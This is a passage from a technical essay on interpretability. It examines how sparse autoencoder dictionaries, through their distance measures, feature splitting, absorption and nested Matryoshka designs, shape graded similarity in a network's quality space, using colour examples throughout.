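Suppose a dictionary represents red with a single latent, which has strength 1 for crimson and 0.6 for scarlet. The cosine between the two codes is 1, the same as for identical shades, while the Euclidean distance is 0.4. Euclidean distance is better if strength carries information about the shade, but it requires a common scale for all latents. Analysts usually set this scale by giving every decoder direction a length of 1.

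Another option drops the strengths and counts shared latents. If *S*ᵢ is the set of latents active for input *i*, the Jaccard similarity is

$$J(i,j)=\frac{|S_i\cap S_j|}{|S_i\cup S_j|}.$$

If two inputs each have 64 active latents and share 32 of them, their Jaccard similarity is 32/96, or one third. This measure is graded only if neighbouring shades share some but not all of their active latents.

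All three measures depend on how finely the dictionary divides each region of the space. If crimson and scarlet activate a single "red" latent at the same strength, their cosine is 1. If each has its own latent, the cosine is 0, the same as for crimson and green. Larger dictionaries do split latents this way, so two reds can be identical under a small dictionary and completely different under a larger one.

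Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem for texts in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They recorded which of an SAE's 65,536 latents each text activated, then clustered the texts by Jaccard similarity. On tweets labelled by emotion, the clusters didn't match the labels, and neither did clusters made from general-purpose text embeddings (vectors that a network produces to represent whole items, such as texts or pictures). Jiang and colleagues point out that if an SAE has many more latents for sadness than for surprise, clustering may separate kinds of sadness from one another more than it separates sadness from surprise.

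*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that overlap between active latents broadly followed human groupings of concepts, but slightly less well than the cosine between raw embeddings did. When the experimenters changed an input's meaning in controlled ways, the change in its active latents often did not match people's judgements of how much the meaning had changed.

Graded similarity is possible on separate axes if the axes come from similarity data. SPoSE, a method for modelling human judgements, gives each object a short list of non-negative numbers, most of them near zero, and measures similarity by the plain inner product *s*ᵢⱼ. As *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) explains, people look at three objects and choose the most similar pair, and the model predicts their choice with

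$$\Pr(i,j\mid i,j,k)=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}}+e^{s_{ik}}+e^{s_{jk}}}.$$

Fitting this formula gives shared dimensions to objects that people find alike. An SAE's loss rewards only sparse and accurate reconstruction, so crimson and scarlet will share latents only if sharing lowers the loss.

Separate axes keep unrelated dimensions apart better, because an analyst can leave some of them out. Jiang and colleagues generated 960 news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, time frame and writing style. When they kept only the latents whose labels matched one of these properties, the clusters followed that property more closely than clusters from other embeddings, which mostly followed topic. In a separate test on film descriptions that used all the latents, the SAE clusters reflected how the descriptions began, for example with "A" or "An". One weakness of filtering is that it relies on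 labels, which are a language model's descriptions of what the latents respond to.

### Weighting by decoder directions

An analyst can make the crimson and scarlet latents similar again by using their decoder directions. If the columns of *D* are the latents' decoder directions, the table becomes their Gram matrix, *M* = *D*ᵀ*D*. Suppose the directions are (1, 0) for crimson, (0.96, 0.28) for scarlet, (−0.6, 0.8) for green and (0.8, −0.6) for a fourth latent, which represents a low hum.

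| Measure | Crimson and scarlet | Crimson and green | Crimson and hum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code cosine, one latent for both reds | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Code cosine, separate latents | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decoder-weighted cosine, separate latents | 0.96 | −0.60 | 0.80 |

Weighting by decoder directions puts the three colours in a sensible order, but it also makes the hum almost as similar to crimson as scarlet is. The code cosine avoids that mistake but gives the hum the same score as green, so it doesn't distinguish a very different colour from something that isn't a colour.

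The decoder-weighted similarity is also nearly the raw similarity that the analyst started with. An SAE's reconstruction is **ŷ** = *D***h** + **c**. Without the offset **c**, the inner product of two reconstructions is

$$(\hat{\mathbf{y}}_i-\mathbf{c})^{\mathsf T}(\hat{\mathbf{y}}_j-\mathbf{c})=(D\mathbf{h}_i)^{\mathsf T}(D\mathbf{h}_j)=\mathbf{h}_i^{\mathsf T}D^{\mathsf T}D\,\mathbf{h}_j .$$

Kasalický, Spišák and colleagues (2025), in *The Future is Sparse*, use this identity in a recommendation system. Their decoder has no offset, and they train it to preserve the direction of each embedding, so the cosine between two reconstructions is close to the cosine between the original embeddings. For distances the offset cancels out, and the triangle inequality limits the difference:

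$$\bigl|\,\lVert\hat{\mathbf{y}}_i-\hat{\mathbf{y}}_j\rVert-\lVert\mathbf{y}_i-\mathbf{y}_j\rVert\,\bigr|\le\lVert\mathbf{y}_i-\hat{\mathbf{y}}_i\rVert+\lVert\mathbf{y}_j-\hat{\mathbf{y}}_j\rVert .$$

The right-hand side is the sum of the two reconstruction errors. If the SAE reconstructed both inputs perfectly, the decoder-weighted distance would equal the raw distance.

This is a dilemma for anyone who trains a dictionary to remove the effects of superposition. The identity matrix removes all overlap between latents, even the likeness of crimson to scarlet, while the decoder's Gram matrix restores any overlap that comes only from packing along with the rest. Averaging the two matrices doesn't help, because it halves every overlap. Crimson and scarlet would score 0.48, and crimson and the hum 0.40.

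The hum is an extreme case, since four directions in a plane have to overlap heavily. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an SAE with 12,288 latents for 1,024-dimensional embeddings, in which the vast majority of decoder directions were nearly at right angles to each other. Accidental overlaps in such a dictionary should mostly be small. The identity matrix is still not a safe approximation, because the few pairs of latents like crimson and scarlet matter most for graded similarity and would hardly show in the overall distribution of about 75 million pairs.

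Besides likeness or packing, overlap could encode how features combine. Claflin (2026) argues for this in *Feature Integration Spaces*, with the example of "surprise" and "diagnosis" together producing anxiety. If so, a decoder-weighted distance would treat features that combine as if they were similar. Claflin trained an SAE together with a component for such combinations, which lowered the reconstruction error by 41 per cent. Most of the improvement came from linear terms, so this is weak evidence that overlap encodes combinations.

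### Sparse codes in retrieval and vision-language models

Retrieval systems, which find the items most similar to a query, provide a practical test of distances between codes. Kasalický and colleagues compressed embeddings of media items into codes with 32 active latents out of 4,096. In offline tests, the decoder-weighted cosine gave the best balance between accuracy and storage. They used the plain code cosine, which treats latents as separate axes, in a live test with about 8.5 million users per version. The click-through rate was only 1.35 per cent lower than with the full embeddings, so the plain cosine preserved most of the similarity that mattered for recommendations. But a recommender can succeed by finding broadly similar items, whereas a quality space must also get the distances between close neighbours right.

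Other retrieval systems train the codes for similarity directly. *PUMA* (2026) ranks items by the inner product of their codes, but its training also rewards codes that reproduce the rankings of the original embeddings, so this method too pushes similarity between codes toward raw similarity. Both *PUMA* and *Beyond Matryoshka* (2025) add a contrastive loss, which pulls the codes of matching items together and pushes others apart. That may improve retrieval, but it is a problem for a quality space if the matches come from the analyst's data and not from the network under study.

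Treating latents as separate axes can hide much of the similarity between two inputs, as in models that embed images and text in one space. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on four such models, including CLIP. Almost all latents were active mainly for images or mainly for text. A photograph and its caption therefore share few active latents, so the cosine similarity between their codes should be close to zero, even though training brings their embeddings together.

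Papadimitriou and colleagues found the link between the two in the decoder directions. For a latent *p* active for images and a latent *q* active for text, their Bridge Score is

$$B_{pq}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[h^{\text{image}}_p\,h^{\text{text}}_q\bigr]\;\langle\mathbf{d}_p,\mathbf{d}_q\rangle,$$

where the average is over matching images and captions. The score is high when the two latents are often active for matching items and have similar directions. An image latent for surfboards, for example, has links to a varied group of text latents. Adding up the scores of all pairs gives the average of **h**ᵀ*D*ᵀ*D***h**′ over matching items, where **h** and **h**′ are the codes of an image and its caption. The Bridge Score therefore breaks the decoder-weighted similarity down into the contributions of individual pairs of latents.

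They also found that many latents active for only one medium had directions nearly perpendicular to the difference between images and text. They attribute this to the SAE's selection step. If images tend to give a latent a slightly higher score than text does, the latent may often be among the top *k* for images but rarely for text. The selection step can therefore create a gap between two domains in the codes without a comparable gap in the network. This weakens the case for using codes to decide which qualities belong to separate spaces.

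### Distances within groups of latents

A more selective method keeps the overlap between related latents and ignores the rest. Suppose an analyst sorts the latents into groups, such as one for colour and one for sound. If *D*₉ contains the decoder directions of group *g* and **h**₉ the strengths of its latents, the distance between two inputs within the group is

$$d_g(i,j)=\lVert D_g(\mathbf{h}_{g,i}-\mathbf{h}_{g,j})\rVert .$$

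In the colour group, crimson is 0.28 from scarlet and 1.79 from green. The hum activates no colour latent, so the formula would treat it as zero and place it at a distance of 1 from crimson, closer than green. An analyst has to leave the distance undefined when either input has no active latent in the group, so that the colour measure compares colours only with each other.

This works only if the groups are right, and decoder directions don't reliably identify them. In the example, sorting the four latents into two groups by direction would put the hum with the two reds and leave green alone. The groups would then reflect the packing they are meant to remove. Sorting by direction has worked in some cases. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) used it to find groups of latents for days, months and years in GPT-2. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of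 pathology foundation models* (2026) also clusters latents by direction, and gives every model the same number of groups so that a model with more latents doesn't have more chances to match a given cell type. The analyst must also choose that number.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, compared five ways to group latents from the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They took three latents each for colours, days and temperatures, and checked which measures grouped latents of the same kind. The cosine between decoder directions and the correlation between activation strengths both failed. The two best measures were conditional co-activation, which is the probability that one latent is active given that another is, and the couplings of an Ising model. The test used only nine latents, but the reason for the failures is general. Latents that cover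 neighbouring parts of one quality may never be active together, and their directions needn't be close.

The Ising model, which comes from physics, handles latents that exclude one another. It records each latent as active (*s* = 1) or inactive (*s* = −1) and fits

$$p(\mathbf{s})\propto\exp\Bigl(\sum_{p<q}J_{pq}\,s_p\,s_q+\sum_p u_p\,s_p\Bigr).$$

The numbers *u*ₚ account for how often each latent is active overall. The coupling *J*ₚᵩ measures the direct relation between two latents, and is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if one tends to exclude the other. Bhalla and colleagues count strong couplings of either sign as evidence that latents belong together. When they applied the method to a whole dictionary without labels, they found separate groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements.

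However, two latents that exclude each other don't always concern the same quality. Latents for unrelated subjects that rarely share a text, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, could also have a negative coupling. Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of grouping a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the pattern of co-activation less clear.

Other results favour comparing latents by their activations or effects rather than their directions. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) found that latents clustered by activation pattern but not by decoder direction. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) started from a latent for weddings and searched for related ones. Latents with similar effects on the language model Gemma were more clearly related in theme than latents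 with similar directions. The experimenters judged this by eye, but grouping by effects has the advantage of reflecting how the network uses the features.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It compared latents from two GPT-2 dictionaries and found that, for pairs whose directions had a cosine above 0.5, the cosine accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in how similarly they activated. But latents in different dictionaries can both respond to the same input. Within one dictionary, the crimson and scarlet latents compete to be among the few that are active, so they can have similar directions and rarely be active together.

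Decoder directions are more useful once the groups are known. Bhalla and colleagues plotted days and colours in several ways, and the most faithful plots came from projecting the raw activations onto the subspace spanned by a group's decoder directions. Plots that used the latents' strengths as coordinates were less faithful, as were plots of partial reconstructions, which *d*₉ compares. If *P*₉ is the projection, the corresponding distance is ‖*P*₉(**y**ᵢ − **y**ⱼ)‖. The dictionary only selects the subspace, and the distance is computed from the raw activations. However, any other feature whose direction overlaps the colour subspace, such as the hum, also changes the colour distance.

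### Building the groups into the dictionary

Some newer dictionaries learn groups of latents during training. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, divide the latents into blocks of a few dimensions and keep the *k* blocks with the largest overall strength. A block's strength shows how strongly a concept is present, and the coordinates inside it show which version of the concept is present. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) suggests that a dictionary could therefore represent a whole colour circle with one block instead of a separate latent for each shade.

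The axes inside a block are arbitrary, because rotating them leaves the reconstruction unchanged. A measure of distance within a block therefore makes sense only if rotation leaves it unchanged too. Euclidean distance meets this condition, but counting shared coordinates does not. In one design, the directions within a block are at right angles and have length 1, so *d*₉ is ‖**h**₉,ᵢ − **h**₉,ⱼ‖.

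Fel and colleagues tested three designs on artificial data made from known circles, spheres and other shapes. The blocks accounted for 93 to 97 per cent of the variance in each shape's contribution, compared with about 53 per cent for an ordinary TopK SAE. On the image model DINOv3, blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when up to 16 were available. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds a penalty that shrinks unneeded dimensions, so the analyst doesn't have to fix the exact size of each block in advance.

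A single block can vary along several dimensions of quality. One block in DINOv3 covers images ranging from cabbage leaves to cauliflower florets, which differ in both shape and texture. If a network represented the green of a cabbage in a vegetable block and the same green on a car in a vehicle block, a distance measured within one block could not compare the two greens. Block dictionaries give graded similarity within a concept, but whether they separate colour from shape depends on the network's concepts.

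### Hierarchies of latents

General latents can also make distances between codes graded without using decoder directions. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) looked for families of latents by how often they were active together. It describes a family as a general parent latent and more specific latents that are often active with the parent but rarely with one another.

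Suppose every colour activates three latents equally, one for colour in general, one for its broad category and one for the exact shade. Crimson and scarlet then share the latents for colour and red, so their cosine is 2/3. Crimson and a green share only the colour latent, so their cosine is 1/3, and crimson and a hum share no latents, so theirs is 0. This code orders the similarities correctly and keeps sound apart from colour, even when its table is the identity matrix.

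The similarities still follow category boundaries. A red that is barely distinguishable from an orange shares only the colour latent with it, so their cosine is 1/3, the same as for crimson and green. This fails the discrimination test, because neighbours one JND apart should be the most similar. Overlapping categories would help. For instance, shades near the boundary could activate both the red and the orange latents.

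In a hierarchy, general latents must also stay active when the specific latents under them are. If the red latent stopped responding to crimson because the crimson latent already represented it, the cosine between crimson and scarlet would fall from 2/3 to about 0.41. Matryoshka SAEs encourage general latents, because small subsets of the dictionary have to reconstruct the activations on their own. A stricter design could use tree-structured sparsity, in which a specific latent can be active only if its parent is.

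## How dictionary size changes the features found

An analyst must choose the number of latents before training a sparse autoencoder. The training loss doesn't determine this number, because a larger dictionary can usually reconstruct the activations more accurately with about the same number of active latents. *Scaling Monosemanticity* estimated the best number of latents for Claude 3 Sonnet at different amounts of compute, and this number kept growing with compute over the range tested. By this method, a team with more compute should use more latents to describe the same network.

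"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports on three dictionaries trained on one layer, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. In a sample of ten million tokens, 2 per cent of the latents in the smallest dictionary never became active, compared with 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest. That leaves roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million working latents. If each working latent were a dimension of the network's quality space, the number of dimensions would depend on the dictionary used.

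Analysts often choose the dictionary size that gives them the most interpretable latents. *Med-SegLens* (2026), a study of networks that segment medical images, compared dictionaries with 8, 16 and 32 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions. It chose the 16-fold dictionary because the smallest had vague latents and the largest had fragmented concepts and many inactive latents. This is a sensible way to choose a research tool, but it doesn't account for which inputs the network can tell apart.

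### From one latent to several

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) named feature splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a language model with a single layer of 512 MLP neurons. One of their examples is base64, which writes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64. The dictionary of 4,096 had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. Together these covered roughly what the single latent had. The dictionary of 16,384 had many more base64 latents.

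The narrower latents also differed in their effects on the model's predictions. In the smallest dictionary, a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose made general continuations such as "denominator" more likely. In the dictionary with 16,384 latents, a latent for "the" in machine learning text made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. This difference is some evidence that the model itself uses the finer distinction.

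Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of "true features". Many of these would lie in tight clusters, and a smaller dictionary would have one latent for each cluster. If so, size matters less than it seems, because every dictionary represents the same features in more or less detail. However, they also found that latents from a small dictionary could merge as well as split in a larger one, so the refinement was more complicated than a tree.

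### New features and finer versions of old ones

A larger dictionary may split up information that a smaller one already captured, or add information that the smaller one missed. To separate these cases, Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues developed a method called stitching in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They added the contribution of a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller SAE's reconstruction and measured the error again. If the error fell, the latent had supplied missing information, and they called it novel. If the error rose, the smaller SAE had already represented that information, and the reconstruction now contained it twice. In that case, they could swap the latent for its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

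Testing every combination of latents would have taken too long, so they used decoder directions as a shortcut. A latent *i* from the larger dictionary counted as novel if its best match in the smaller one was poor:

$$\max_j\,\cos\bigl(\mathbf{d}^{\text{large}}_i,\mathbf{d}^{\text{small}}_j\bigr)<\theta .$$

They set θ to 0.7 for eight GPT-2 small dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and to 0.4 for two Gemma 2 2B dictionaries, with 16,384 and 32,768. When the GPT-2 dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger dictionary's latents (43 per cent) were novel. Adding them to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10 per cent. One novel latent responded to the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, twice as much as the larger SAE's.

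The other 879 latents had close counterparts in the smaller dictionary. Some were simple splits, but others resembled several of the smaller dictionary's latents at once. Leask and colleagues explain the second pattern with an imagined network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary needs six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, and a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combined latents, even if the network represents colour and shape independently.

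This change would alter the similarities as well as the number of dimensions. With six latents, a blue square and a blue circle share one of their two active latents, so the cosine between their codes is ½. With nine, they share none, so the cosine is 0, the same as for a blue square and a red circle. The larger dictionary also has no latent for blue, so an analyst can no longer pick out the colour latents to compare the two figures by colour alone.

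Leask and colleagues tested whether real latents combine simpler ones in this way by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four to rebuild each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size.

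The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions, so the latents are not just sums of simpler ones. The meta-SAE's size was also a choice, so there is no more reason to consider its parts basic than the latents they came from. Leask and colleagues conclude that no one size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend trying several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. That advice works for someone who wants to detect or change a particular behaviour, but a quality space should have the same structure whatever the task.

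### Gaps in general latents

When features form a hierarchy, a larger dictionary can keep a general latent but stop it from activating on some of the inputs it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this in *A is for Absorption*, using a task in which Gemma-2-2B had to name the first letter of a word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the model's activations, then looked for latents that classified words the same way. One dictionary of about 16,000 latents had what appeared to be a latent for words starting with S. It was active on most such words, but not on "short", which the probe classified correctly. A latent for the word "short" was active instead.

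The "short" latent carried the first-letter information in place of the main latent. The cosine between its decoder direction and the probe's direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active on "short", so it contributed a similar amount in the probe's direction. Switching it off harmed the model's ability to name the letter far more than switching off any other latent. After Chanin and colleagues removed the part of its direction that matched the probe, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. They call this feature absorption, because the network still represented "short" as an S-word and used that information, but the dictionary assigned it to a different latent.

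Absorption makes codes sparser without making reconstruction less accurate. Suppose a network represents a certain scarlet as redness at strength 1 plus a small extra feature at strength 0.2, with directions at right angles. A faithful code is (1, 0.2), and its sparsity penalty is proportional to 1.2. But the SAE can learn to point the scarlet latent along the sum of the two features. That latent then reconstructs the scarlet perfectly with the red latent off, and its strength is √1.04, so the penalty falls from 1.2 to about 1.02.

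Absorption leaves a gap in a quality dimension, because the red latent no longer activates on scarlet. Take a second red that has redness at strength 1 and no latent of its own. In the faithful code, it lies 0.2 from scarlet. After absorption, its code is (1, 0) and scarlet's is (0, 1.02), so the distance is 1.43, about seven times as large. Going by the red latent alone, scarlet would be less red than a pale pink that activates the latent weakly. The distance between neighbouring shades would depend on which of them had specialised latents, so the code would fail both the discrimination test and the graded similarity test. The decoder-weighted distance between the two reds would still be 0.2, because it depends only on the reconstructions.

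Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including their own SAEs for two other language models. It became more common as dictionaries got larger and codes got sparser. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives their highest average rates as about 35% of the words that the probe had classified correctly. The true rate is probably higher, because Chanin and colleagues counted a case only when the main latents were completely inactive and a single other latent had clearly replaced them.

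These experiments concern spelling, but colours also meet the condition that produces absorption, since anything scarlet is also red. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) states more generally that dictionary learning tends to preserve a feature if the others can still vary as freely when it is off. Redness does not meet this condition, because scarlet cannot be present without it.

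The theory may still describe trained dictionaries imperfectly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the proof by Chanin and colleagues covers one narrow family of dictionaries and doesn't show that the best possible dictionary absorbs features. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), none of 200 SAEs trained on artificial data recovered all the known features, although reconstruction was nearly perfect, and none produced the merged features that theory predicts for nested features. If real dictionaries behave like this, an analyst cannot repair them just by looking for general latents with gaps.

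### The number of active latents

The analyst also chooses how sparse the codes will be by setting *k* or the penalty λ. L0 is the average number of active latents per input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value and that other values give the wrong features, whereas many researchers have treated it as a free choice between sparser codes and better reconstruction.

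Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's main evidence comes from artificial activations made of 50 features at right angles to each other, with 11 active on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, it learned many of them and mixed others together. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, and the mixtures reconstructed the activations better than the true features did at that L0, with an error of 2.73 against 4.88. They also proved that when L0 is too low, training moves an SAE away from the true features even if it starts with them.

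The mixtures follow the correlations between features. A latent includes a positive component of features that often occur with its own, and a negative component of features that rarely do. For example, a point in an image can't be both red and green, so a latent for red might contain some negative green. It might also contain some roundness if the training images had many tomatoes. Distances based on the latent's decoder direction would then exaggerate the difference between red and green, and make red things seem more similar to round ones.

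For dictionaries of 32,768 latents in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the best L0 for classifying text was about 200. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. In the first-letter experiments, latents for first letters were cleanest at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the later ones. The two studies used different dictionaries and tasks, but together they suggest that one sparsity level won't suit every feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs of this within a single dictionary with an L0 of 750, where some latents seemed purer than at 200 and others more mixed.

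They propose finding the right L0 by measuring the average overlap between decoder directions, which was lowest at the correct value in their artificial data. They recommend this mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong. Their artificial features were all at right angles, so any overlap between decoder directions was an error. If overlap in a quality space reflects real similarity, choosing the L0 that minimises it could remove what the analyst is trying to measure.

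*HiPACE* (2026) calculates when a penalty will erase the differences between related features. (It calls this absorption too, although here the general latent replaces the specific ones.) Suppose *k* members of a family, such as several shades of red in one picture, are present at once, and each adds its own component of size α to what they share. A single latent for the family becomes the cheaper code when the penalty exceeds

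$$\lambda_c=\alpha^2\,\frac{k}{k-1}.$$

The family latent uses *k* − 1 fewer active latents, each penalized by λ, but leaves an error of *k*α². Setting the total penalty saved equal to this error gives the formula. For three shades with α = 0.2, the threshold is 0.06. If the shades differ half as much, it falls to 0.015. As the penalty rises, the finest differences therefore disappear first, and Rosenthal builds the whole space from these differences.

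### Nested dictionaries

The best-tested remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, arrange the latents in a fixed order and train several dictionaries at once, each containing all the smaller ones. If **ŷ**ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents, the main part of the loss is

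$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\lVert\mathbf{y}-\hat{\mathbf{y}}_m\rVert^2 .$$

For Gemma-2-2B, the set 𝓜 contained five dictionary sizes, from 2,048 to 65,536 latents. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct every input using only the first 2,048 latents. Suppose a general red latent is among these and a scarlet latent comes later. If the red latent stopped activating on scarlet inputs, the smallest dictionary's reconstruction error would increase.

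With an average of 40 active latents, a Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary SAE. It used an average of one latent per letter instead of three. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept the general latent intact and also had one for "Lily".

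The drawbacks were modest. The share of variance explained fell from 72 to 70 per cent, and training took about 50 per cent longer. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the general category may be the one that affects the network's behaviour, so keeping general latents could also make a dictionary more faithful to the network.

Using nested dictionaries requires the analyst to choose a list of sizes instead of one. Bussmann and colleagues found more absorption with three nested dictionaries than with five. Using ten reduced absorption slightly further but made the latents harder to interpret. Choosing the sizes at random during training worked about as well as a fixed list on most measures, so the exact sizes may not matter much. Latents that first appear at the same size can presumably still absorb one another, since no smaller dictionary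 contains one without the other. Researchers are still developing alternatives, such as *Tree SAE* (2026), which is also designed to learn hierarchies of latents.

### Sizes as levels of grain

A defender of sparse features can reply that dictionaries of different sizes are compatible. The same patch can be described as both red and scarlet without contradiction. Likewise, a small dictionary might describe a network's quality space in less detail than a large one does.

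In Rosenthal's theory, "red" and "scarlet" both name ranges of qualities. The perceiver's just noticeable differences determine how many qualities there are, and someone who learns fifty new colour words gains no new qualities or dimensions of colour. If latents are like colour words, they are ways of dividing up the quality space rather than its dimensions, and the structure of the space comes from somewhere else.

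The reply could still be right that every dictionary divides up the same space. For that, the divisions would have to nest. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting in a way that makes this exact. If θ is the set of inputs that activate a broad latent, and θ₁ to θᵣ are the sets for the narrower latents that replace it, then

$$\theta\approx\bigcup_{j=1}^{r}\theta_j,\qquad \theta_j\cap\theta_l\approx\varnothing\ \text{ for } j\neq l .$$

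The base64 latents come fairly close to this, but merged latents and combinations such as "blue square" don't. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* matched latents from the smallest Claude dictionary with latents from the largest, and some of those pairs don't either. For example, it paired a latent for villainous plots to take over the world with one for expressions of a desire to seize power. Going by these descriptions, neither is a finer version of the other, since people can plot without expressing a desire for power, and vice versa.

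Even perfect nesting would not be enough. If the narrower latents never overlap, two shades that shared a broad latent will share nothing after the split, as when the cosine between crimson and scarlet fell from 1 to 0. A more detailed map should add distinctions without losing the information about what is close to what. The order of distances would therefore have to stay constant as well. For any three inputs *a*, *b* and *c*,

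$$d_{\text{small}}(a,b)<d_{\text{small}}(a,c)\;\Longrightarrow\; d_{\text{large}}(a,b)<d_{\text{large}}(a,c).$$

The larger dictionary may distinguish distances between inputs that the smaller one treats as equal, but it must not reverse or erase a difference in distance that the smaller one found. Plain codes break this rule when a red feature splits into crimson and scarlet, because crimson is then as far from scarlet as from green.

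Nested codes can better preserve the order of similarities as the dictionary grows. In the earlier hierarchy of latents for colour, broad category and exact shade, crimson had a cosine of 2/3 with scarlet and 1/3 with both orange and green. If a larger dictionary adds a level that separates warm colours from cool ones, the cosines become 3/4 with scarlet, 1/2 with orange and 1/4 with green. Scarlet is still closest to crimson, and orange is now correctly placed closer than green. But crimson's cosine with scarlet has gone from twice its cosine with green to three times, although the network hasn't changed. Rosenthal measures similarity by counting steps, so he would need the ratios between distances to stay constant as well as the order.

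Decoder-weighted distances come closest to meeting all these requirements. Reconstruction error limits how far they can differ from the distances between raw activations, so they approach those distances as dictionaries grow and the error shrinks. In the GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues, the mean squared error fell from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.14 with 98,304, while the number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44. This convergence supports the levels-of-grain reply but weakens the case for the sparse features, because the geometry that stays constant across sizes is the one the analyst had before training any dictionary.

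Stitching compares latents rather than stimuli, so it doesn't show how often changing the dictionary size reorders the distances between stimuli. An analyst could measure this by giving the same set of closely spaced stimuli to dictionaries of several sizes and counting how often the order reverses or a difference is lost. Splitting and absorption would disrupt the distances between similar stimuli most, so a comparison that used only widely different stimuli, such as photographs of unrelated objects, could miss most of the disruption.

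## Continuous qualities such as hue

Nearly every patch of colour has a hue, which can vary continuously, but a latent is usually off. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents with 64 active at a time, the average latent is active on 0.2 per cent of inputs. A single latent that was active for every coloured patch could in principle encode hue in its strength. But because hue is circular, a strength that rose steadily from red through green and blue would have to drop suddenly on the way back to red. A sparse dictionary therefore has to divide hue among several latents, and the similarity between two hues depends on that division.

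### Sparse coding of natural colours

Belsten, Frady and Olshausen (2026), in *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes*, applied sparse coding to colour to explain the unique hues, which are the red, green, blue and yellow that people don't see as mixtures of other colours. Orange, for example, is not a unique hue because it looks like a mixture of red and yellow. Vision scientists disagree about whether the unique hues have a special status, and attempts to find neurons tuned to them have mostly been inconclusive.

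Belsten and colleagues used 503 images of natural scenes without man-made objects. They simulated how the eye's three types of cone would respond to each of the more than 225 million pixels, then rotated and rescaled the three responses to make them uncorrelated and equally variable. One of the resulting axes runs from dark to light, and the other two compare the responses of different cone types.

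Highly saturated colours turned out to be much more common than in a Gaussian distribution with the same variance, especially in certain directions. Sparse coding tends to align its vectors with such directions, because a vector that points along one can describe many extreme colours on its own. For each colour **x**, the method finds the strengths *s*ᵢ that minimise

$$E=\tfrac12\Bigl\lVert\mathbf{x}-\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i\,\mathbf{a}_i\Bigr\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i,\qquad s_i\ge 0,$$

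and then adjusts the vectors **a**ᵢ to lower *E* over the whole set of colours. This is almost the loss of a ReLU SAE, but a search takes the place of the encoder. The experimenters fix the number of vectors, *m*, in advance. Four is the minimum, because fewer vectors cannot reach every part of a three-dimensional space without negative strengths.

| Vectors | Colours they point to |
|---|---|
| 4 | red, yellow-green, bluish black, bluish white |
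| 5 | red, yellow-green, blue, black, white |
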